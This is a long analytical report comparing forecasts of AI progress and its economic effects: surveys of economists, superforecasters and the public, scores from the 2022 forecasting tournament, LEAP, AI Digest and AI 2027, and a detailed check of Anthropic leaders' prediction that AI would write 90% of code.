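Small differences between such dates mean little. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how a survey frames the question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. They also find that the dates have been getting earlier. AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart.

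METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that AI can complete. The institute also asked the panelists when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

The experts seem to have expected progress on this measure to slow sharply. When the survey began in April 2026, the best model could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, more than a doubling in eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight is only slightly more than another doubling, but the experts expected it to take over three years. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

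### What economists expect for growth and jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from the AI industry and AI policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

Respondents first estimated the likelihood of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

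Economists expect AI to improve considerably but forecast nearly ordinary economic growth. Their median forecast was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with average US growth of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. If AI progress is rapid, they expect growth of 3.3% a year in the first period and 3.5% in the second. The US last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

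Most official projections are even lower than the economists', by about half a percentage point a year in the short run and a full point in the long run. Karger and colleagues collected nine forecasts for 2025–2029 that were current in March 2026. Eight, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the International Monetary Fund, were between 1.9% and 2.1%, while the White House budget office's was 2.8%. The two available projections for 2045–2049 were 1.3% and 1.6%.

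When economists explained their forecasts, they most often argued that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The economists' forecasts for employment differ more from the official ones. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The economists expect it to fall to 61.0% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, while the CBO projects about 62.2% for 2050.

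AI accounts for little of that difference. Even if AI progress is slow, the economists expect participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, three points below the CBO's projection. Their overall forecast is only about one point lower, at 58.3%. In the rapid scenario they expect 55.0%, which is 4.2 points lower than in the slow scenario. Among the roughly 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, that gap is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

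Economists expect unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. Unemployment can stay low while labor force participation falls, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the survey to LEAP's panel. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the earlier study. Opinions may have changed as AI improved, or LEAP may include different economists. The LEAP economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%, but for 2050 it was 3.0%, half a percentage point higher than in the earlier study.

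Computer scientists gave the rapid scenario a lower median probability than economists did (15%), but they expected it to have larger effects. If progress is rapid, their median forecasts are 5.0% growth in 2030, compared with 3.0% among LEAP's economists, and 50% participation in 2050, compared with 55%. This suggests that academic computer scientists and economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to output and jobs.

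LEAP's answers on rapid progress are also hard to reconcile with its answers on AGI. Across all the experts, the median chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 was 20%, about the chance that the answers on AGI imply for 2039. Yet the rapid scenario includes robots and seems at least as demanding as AGI. The gap may exist because panelists only had to judge which of three scenarios would be closest to reality. AI could be closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" in 2030 and still fail to beat the best professionals in every occupation.

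### Lab leaders' forecasts that are not yet due

According to Murphy and colleagues, the leaders of frontier labs predict human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some lab leaders expect AGI within one to four years. The median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and so would give these leaders well under a 20% chance of being right if they meant AGI in LEAP's sense. The leaders probably mean something less strict. Amodei, for example, predicted that in 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than "almost all humans at almost all things", which allows for exceptions that LEAP's definition rules out.

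In May 2025, Amodei also suggested that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, as Karger and colleagues note. The low end of that range is well above the 6% that economists expect in 2030 even if AI progresses rapidly. Amodei's forecast is not yet due, and it will be hard to score because "could" is compatible with a 20% chance of mass unemployment or an 80% chance. Altman's prediction that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear is even harder to score because it has no date.

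Some of the leaders' best-known statements are closer to hopes than forecasts. Murphy and colleagues write that leaders of AI companies forecast systems that cure all diseases and greatly increase economic growth by the 2030s. For the first claim, they cite Hassabis's remark that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. For the second, they cite an essay in which Amodei calls growth of 20% a year in the developing world "a dream scenario" and perhaps a goal. Both men were describing what they hope for, not how likely it is. Treating these hopes as forecasts makes the gap between lab leaders and everyone else look wider than it is.

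### Which forecasts can be compared

The table compares outside forecasts with insiders' forecasts. It includes the growth rates that Sacher and colleagues calculated from surveys of US adults and Anthropic staff.

| Quantity | Wording or method | Answers | Can the answers be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US growth, direct forecast | Average yearly change in GDP over 2025–2029 | Economists 2.5%; AI industry and policy experts 2.5%; superforecasters 2.5%; public 2.4% | Yes, with each other and with the official projections |
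| US growth, official and private projections | Baseline projection for 2025–2029 | Eight forecasts of 1.9–2.1%; White House budget office 2.8% | Yes, with the direct forecasts |
| US growth, implied by beliefs about AI | Growth in the year to January 2030, from a model that uses people's answers about AI | US adults 5.4%; Anthropic staff 17.1% | Only with each other |
| AI-assisted work | Share of US working hours in 2030 that generative AI assists | LEAP experts 18%; LEAP public 10% | Yes |
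| US unemployment | Economists: the rate in 2030. Amodei: what AI "could" cause within five years of May 2025 | Economists 5%; Amodei 10–20% | Loosely, because Amodei gave no probability |
| Human-level AI | LEAP: the year most panelists agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100. Lab leaders: their own definitions | LEAP experts 2050; superforecasters 2047; lab leaders 2026–2029 | No, because the definitions and conditions differ |

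Outsiders disagree with each other about economic growth. The US public expects more growth than economists do, but less than Anthropic's staff. The median US adult's answers imply growth of 5.4%, more than double the economists' forecast and well above the 3.3% that economists expect even with rapid AI progress.

The public gives a very different answer when asked about growth directly. The median member of the public forecast growth of 2.4% in Karger and colleagues' survey and 2.5% in LEAP's, almost exactly what the economists forecast on the same question.

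Part of the difference arises because the 5.4% is for a single year, whereas the direct forecasts are averages over five years. If the economy grew by 2.5% a year for four years and then by 5.4%, the average would be about 3.1%. The rest probably arises because few people work out what their beliefs about AI imply for GDP. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have kept their direct forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

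The 17.1% for Anthropic's staff has the same problem. No direct growth forecast from those employees appears to be public, so we don't know whether they would give a similar figure. The closest group is the 52 industry and policy experts in Karger and colleagues' study, whose median forecast was 2.5%, or 3.7% with rapid progress. Only 27 of them work in the industry, and not all of those at frontier labs. Still, their answers suggest that people who know AI well can forecast quite ordinary growth when asked about growth directly.

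### Do people closer to the technology expect more?

People who work with AI generally expect more from it than the public does, but superforecasters, who have no special closeness to AI, gave earlier dates than LEAP's experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the US over the next twenty years to be good, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Nobody can score these answers, because the question has no measurable outcome. Murphy and colleagues make the same point about a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which also asked for opinions about AI's impact over twenty years.

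Among people who use AI, those who rely on it most also expect the most from it. Anthropic linked the answers in its 2026 survey of Claude users to records of how they used the model. Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work tasks within a year, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them. By comparison, the average US worker in the August survey expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030.

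Claude users' jobs explain some of this difference. About 30% of the respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. The survey also left out people who rarely used Claude. Respondents' views of what AI can do now differed considerably by experience, country and job, but they expected similar progress over the next year. So closeness to the technology may affect how people judge today's AI more than how fast they think it will improve.

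The people who handed over the most work to Claude expected AI to take on more of their tasks, but they were also the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. Anthropic (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling firm YouGov carried out in late 2025. Job losses from AI worried 54% of the people who used AI at work every day, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all.

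Using AI may reassure people, because they see its mistakes or learn to work with it. Or people who already felt secure may have been more willing to try it. Many of these answers are also about people's own prospects. A programmer can expect AI to raise national unemployment and still feel sure of keeping their own job.

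## How experts and generalist forecasters have scored on AI questions

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in one of these fields. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran until October and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. Because both groups had given probabilities years earlier, these questions allow a direct comparison between AI experts and people who are good at forecasting in general.

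### AI specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The superforecasters and the AI experts both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI models' scores on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

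The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened and the resulting Brier score. The scores for the three benchmarks are rough because the questions about them were not yes-or-no questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
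| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The two groups' Brier scores on the Olympiad question look similarly poor, even though the superforecasters' forecasts implied odds of about 42 to 1 against a gold medal and the AI experts' implied about 11 to 1.

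So knowing the field seems to have helped with AI. Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. This may be because experts were too optimistic about climate technology, by a wider margin than superforecasters. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

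In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Their better AI scores could come from understanding the technology, or from the optimism people tend to have about their chosen field, which happened to be closer to the truth in AI. Four outcomes are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since all four depended on much the same improvement in language models. The groups were also small. For example, only nine AI specialists answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI will arrive, compared with more than thirty superforecasters.

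Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, each beat the typical expert and the typical generalist forecaster. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but did not clearly beat extending the trend. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

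The institute found almost no correlation between how accurately participants forecast 2022–2025 and how worried they were about the year 2100. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term danger to trust.

*AI forecasting two years in*, a review of earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, recommends trusting experts' formal forecasts more than their informal statements, and suggests that experts could be accurate with a little training and the right incentives. This is also relevant to insiders' predictions.

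### Older surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers had misjudged their field before, expecting some advances too late and others too soon. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median respondent expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but language models could do so by about 2023. The median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was about 2050, but AI passed that level more than twenty years early. The researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

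These misses suggest that researchers found it harder to predict which tasks AI would master first than to predict that AI would improve. In 2016 laundry looked much easier to them than university mathematics, as it does to most people.

The survey is a poor basis for comparing forecasters, though. Murphy and colleagues point out that Grace's respondents earned nothing extra for accuracy, and that early surveys of this kind often lacked detailed rules for resolving the questions. Respondents also had fewer years in the field and fewer citations than non-respondents, and both traits were associated with expecting human-level AI sooner. Despite this lean toward earlier dates, the median respondent's forecast for the Putnam was decades too late.

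### The first LEAP forecasts to meet their outcomes

LEAP has better rules, but it began only in 2025 and few of its questions have resolved. In its early results, people have also underestimated AI.

In late 2025 the panelists forecast the best score any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 forecast is already too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes this as a sign that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

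A reader's comment on the institute's post gives a reason to discount the result a little. The test set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecasts therefore amounted to about two problems for 2026 and five for 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 level within weeks, but it did so by solving only about three more problems than the experts had forecast for 2026.

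LEAP's forecasts for METR's measure of software task length show the same pattern. By May 2026, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had passed the public's end-of-year forecast of three hours and nearly reached the experts' forecast.

### A Millennium Prize Problem falls early

LEAP's best-known forecast, which can be judged right or wrong depending on how it is scored, concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. When LEAP's panelists considered them in August and September 2025, mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

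A 60% chance by 2040 implies a chance of about 6% a year, assuming the yearly chance *h* is constant. This follows from solving (1 − *h*)¹⁵ = 40%, where the left side is the probability that nothing happens for fifteen years.

On 8 September 2026, within a year of the survey, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI deployed around 10,000 agents. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents solved the problem in about 88 hours, and producing a computer-checked version of the proof took another 17.

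The early solution should lower a reader's confidence in the median expert's forecast, but it does not prove the forecast wrong, because an event with a 6% chance happens about one time in seventeen. Suppose a reader was 80% confident that the yearly chance was 6%, and thought that otherwise it was 30%. A solution in the first year is five times as likely if the yearly chance is 30%, so the reader's confidence in the 6% figure should fall from 80% to about 44%.

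The event is much stronger evidence about disagreements within the panel. The most confident tenth of experts had given at least a 95% chance of a solution by 2040, and the most sceptical tenth had given 10% or less. At a constant rate, 95% implies about 18% a year and 10% implies about 0.7%. A solution in the first year was therefore roughly 26 times as likely under the confident experts' forecasts as under the sceptics'.

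This example provides almost no evidence about whether experts forecast better than other people, because computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public all gave similar probabilities. It may also have been chosen because of its result.

In their written reasons, panelists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the lab was close to solving one of the problems. The sceptics tended to dismiss statements from companies, or argued that AI would need entirely new designs to produce original concepts. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, a leading authority on the problems, who had said in June 2025, "We're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious". That statement proved much less accurate than Hassabis's.

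LEAP counts the problem as solved only once the Clay Institute accepts a solution, which takes at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that this rule made a "yes" by 2027 nearly impossible. He gave it a 2% chance, rising to 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. A solution published in September 2026 can't be formally accepted before late 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and the best scores for that date will go to panelists who focused on the rules rather than on AI.

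The rule also affects the 6%. Some panelists may have lowered their answers for 2027 and 2030 to allow for the delay, which would make them look more sceptical about AI than they were. This matters less for 2040. If they allowed two years for the delay, so that 60% referred to a solution by 2038, the yearly chance would be about 7%. The delay could easily be longer than that, since the Clay Institute took over seven years to confirm that the earlier solution met its conditions. A similar wait would push confirmation of this one past 2030.

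Forecasters on the public website Metaculus had also expected a longer wait. In June 2026, the median forecast from 17 forecasters on its question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That question is stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result.

### Yearly surveys of people who follow AI closely

Unlike the forecasters in the tournament and LEAP, a third group did not underestimate AI, at least on benchmarks. They answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, which AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part.

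The forecasters were far from typical, and AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much sooner than most of LEAP's experts expect AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

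| Question about the end of 2025 | Figure when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
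| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was about 10% above it. Much of the accuracy on that benchmark therefore came from respondents who had seen o3's result.

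Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups forecast the benchmarks about equally well, and the later group's slightly better score could be due to chance. People can agree on how fast test scores will rise and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

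The survey also covered OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Respondents had to predict both what the technology would do and how OpenAI would choose to describe it.

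The revenue forecast was the furthest off, with actual revenue almost double the prediction. The starting figure respondents saw was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure and the faster growth rates many respondents assumed, the forecast would have been only about $19 billion. Respondents were also overconfident. Of those who gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the revenue figure, only 58% were right.

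People erred in the opposite direction on public concern about technology, which rose much less than they expected. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made similar mistakes. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence of having been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, launched a second survey in January 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", meaning how much AI boosts people's work. Nobody can score the full set until the year ends.

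*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked one forecaster's list of predictions for 2026 after the Mathematical Olympiad in July. The list put the low end of what AI might achieve in mathematics at solving the contest's hardest problem, and several AI systems then solved every problem. A more ambitious prediction was that AI would turn a one-paragraph request into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired game of that kind. This had not happened by the time of the check.

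### "AI 2027", a forecast from people close to a lab

None of these groups is made up of insiders. The closest match to an insiders' forecast with a published score is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario released in April 2025. It draws on generalist skill as well as inside knowledge, because one co-author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and another, Eli Lifland, is a highly ranked forecaster.

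Kokotajlo earned his reputation as a forecaster without inside knowledge, through the blog post *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as reading, in hindsight, like a roughly accurate history of the following years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, and he had less freedom to speculate in public while he worked there. If OpenAI had hired him a year earlier, the post might never have appeared. Other lab employees may be making good forecasts that nobody outside can check.

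In *AI 2027*, AI becomes able to do all the coding that AI research requires and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares actual progress in 2025 with the pace the scenario predicted. For example, if a benchmark score takes nine months to make a rise predicted to take six, progress runs at about 67% of the predicted pace. Their overall figure is between 58% and 66%, depending on how they combine the categories. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

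The authors graded their own predictions, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but they regard the lower, less flattering figures as the better measure. One clear miss was SWE-bench Verified, on which they predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best score at the end of that year was 80.9%. AI Digest's respondents also forecast too high a score on this benchmark.

Some of the shortfall may come from a starting estimate that was too high. One of the scenario's authors explained on the AI Futures Project's blog that a later study by METR, the AI testing organisation, had led them to lower their estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The speedup grew during the year, but only to the level they had originally assumed for early 2025. The author suggested that the grade was therefore arguably too harsh.

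A pace of 65% would delay the scenario without ruling it out. The 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would become about 32 months, ending in late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it expects the scenario's 2027 events to happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This grading covers only 2025, for which the scenario still predicted fairly ordinary progress. The scenario's predictions for 2026 are a harder test, and they have no comparable grade. In March 2026 a commenter on the blog posted an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro that progress was running at about 70% of the scenario's pace, but a rough estimate from one chatbot is weak evidence.

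Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, predicted AGI by 2027 in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. An independent check, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), graded eight of the essay's major predictions. It rated three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, while the tournament's participants expected slower progress, with superforecasters giving an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance. It is hard to say which error was larger because one is a pace and the other a probability, and the two forecasts began almost three years apart.

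### No score for lab staff, and few for jobs

These results do not show how well insiders forecast. The tournament's organisers grouped people by field of expertise, and Epoch AI grouped survey respondents by when they expected human-level machines. LEAP includes lab staff in a wider category of industry professionals. A few of the experts in these studies surely worked at frontier labs, but the studies report their answers only as part of group averages.

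Most of the settled questions also concern benchmarks, so they test only forecasts of narrow capabilities. In 2025 AI scored above the human-expert standard on RE-Bench, whose tasks have clear goals and quick feedback. As Epoch AI notes, real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a high score does not mean AI can do a researcher's job.

The revenue question comes closer to measuring adoption, and even people who expected very fast progress underestimated revenue. But revenue can grow quickly because a few firms spend heavily, and it doesn't measure the effects on those firms' workers.

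Better tests of jobs forecasts will be possible in the next few years. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that people with up to a year's experience would remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. The first of those forecasts is for 2026. The 2022 tournament's questions for 2030 include the share of people in the labour force across rich countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services.

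## Lab leaders' dated predictions about what AI would be able to do

No tournament has scored lab leaders as a group, so the best evidence of their foresight is their public statements. To keep the selection fair, this section includes only predictions that came from people working at a frontier lab at the time, have a date that has passed or will pass by early 2027, and are specific enough to check at least roughly.

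The rule leaves out some apparent successes. In March 2025 Amodei recalled that, in about 2019, people who shared his views had expected models to help write code, talk like human beings and earn billions of dollars within five years. Most of this happened, but the evidence that anyone predicted it is his own recollection after the fact.

Several of the predictions are hedged with words like "may" or "plausible". The grades below show whether the predicted event happened by the given date, but a hedged prediction that failed is a smaller mistake than a firm one.

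### AI writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. Amodei said that a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where" AI writes essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript, 2025). The deadlines were therefore 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026.

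Amodei didn't say whose code his prediction covered. Fortune (2025) took it to cover everyone's, which is a natural reading because his answer was about jobs in general. The most charitable reading is that he meant the code written at Anthropic.

Even on the generous reading, AI reached the 90% share later than predicted. In October 2025, the AI safety group Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the prediction was probably false, based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. A minority of teams had reached 90%, but across the company AI wrote about 50% of the lines that staff merged into the shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if single-use scripts are also counted.

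Redwood Research guessed that Amodei had in effect given a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That would give him a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50%. The post's author had expected the prediction to fail and claimed "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei, meaning that the outcome was a little over twice as likely under the author's forecast as under Amodei's.

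Amodei's miss looks better in light of how little code Claude had been writing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company's in-house institute published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before the Claude Code tool came out in February 2025. If the figure was 3%, a forecaster who expected no change would have been 47 points too low in October, while Amodei was 40 points too high. The two errors were about the same size, but only Amodei predicted a large increase.

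By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code. Anthropic's leaders were saying 90% or more by then, a figure that the institute said included scripts and experimental code. The institute also called its own 80% figure conservative, partly because other software had automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. If one in nine merged lines was generated that way, Claude wrote 90% of the rest.

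In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French report on the filing, put the share of Claude's code written by Claude at 90%. If that figure covers only merged code, Anthropic passed 90% between May and October 2026, 14 to 19 months after Amodei's prediction. If it also includes scripts, the share of merged code could still be between 80% and 90%.

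The twelve-month prediction came true for some individuals. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. But across Anthropic as a whole, AI was writing only a little over 80% of the code two months after the deadline. Amodei had said "may", and Redwood Research notes that people often drop that word when they repeat the prediction.

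### How Amodei answered the critics

In September 2025, as the deadline arrived, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month, he told Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

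Redwood Research objected more to this than to the original forecast. It argued that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that the prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly, and that journalists had reasonably repeated the stronger statement. It asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure and explain what it counted. To Anthropic's credit, the institute did so in its report eight months later, but the figure it gave for May 2026 was lower than what Amodei had called "absolutely true" in October 2025.

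The phrase "a number of companies" also makes the prediction too easy to meet. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* mentions that AI wrote 95% or more of the code at about a quarter of the start-ups in Y Combinator's winter 2025 programme, which was running when Amodei made the prediction. If a few enthusiastic companies are enough, the prediction was true before the three months began.

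### Software firms in general

Across the software industry, the prediction was wrong by a wide margin. DX, a company that measures software teams' productivity, asks developers each quarter how much of their merged code AI wrote (*AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*). According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the average across more than 500 organisations rose from 22% to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. AI was supposed to have reached 90% about four to six months earlier, and to be writing nearly all code by about then.

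AI use then grew much faster. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* covers more than 400 companies from April to June 2026. Even double the first-quarter share of AI-written code would be only 55%. These shares are developers' own estimates, and DX warns that they could be too high or too low. Developers may exaggerate if they think their boss wants to see AI use, or they may not know about code that an agent wrote unattended.

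Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that used a model trained to recognise AI-written code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. The study estimated that AI wrote nearly 30% of US code there in the last quarter of 2024, a higher share than developers reported to DX a year later.

Open-source projects that much other software depends on are at the low end. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 of them for changes that declared AI involvement. The share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Many programmers presumably use AI without declaring it, so the true share must be higher, but no plausible correction for this would bring it to 90% by September 2025.

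At the time, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI had written 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but its estimate was close to DX's. The Information also quoted a start-up founder who would not be surprised if AI was writing or producing the first draft of 90% of front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see.

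### Lines of code and engineering work

Writing 90% of the lines is much less than doing 90% of the engineering. Amodei said in the original answer that programmers would still have to decide what the app was for, how to design it, how it should fit with other code and whether it was secure. Amodei's later remark that a company at 90% "usually" needs just as many engineers is therefore consistent with the March prediction, although it disappointed people who had understood that prediction as a forecast of mass layoffs.

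Anthropic's figures suggest that much of Claude's code is in addition to what engineers would otherwise have written. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% equals 1.6 times an engineer's whole daily output in 2024 (0.2 × 8). Some of that 20% came from Claude without being credited to it, and some came from other automatic tools. Still, much of the rise in Claude's share comes from growth in total code, and an engineer can type nearly as much as before while the percentage written by AI rises sharply.

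The extra code is also worth less per line. An earlier Anthropic study of its staff found that engineers tended to give Claude work that was boring, easy to check or low-stakes, and that they generally supervised it actively. METR (2026) suggests that AI could be speeding up low-stakes coding more than twentyfold, but on code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. AI may also use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job.

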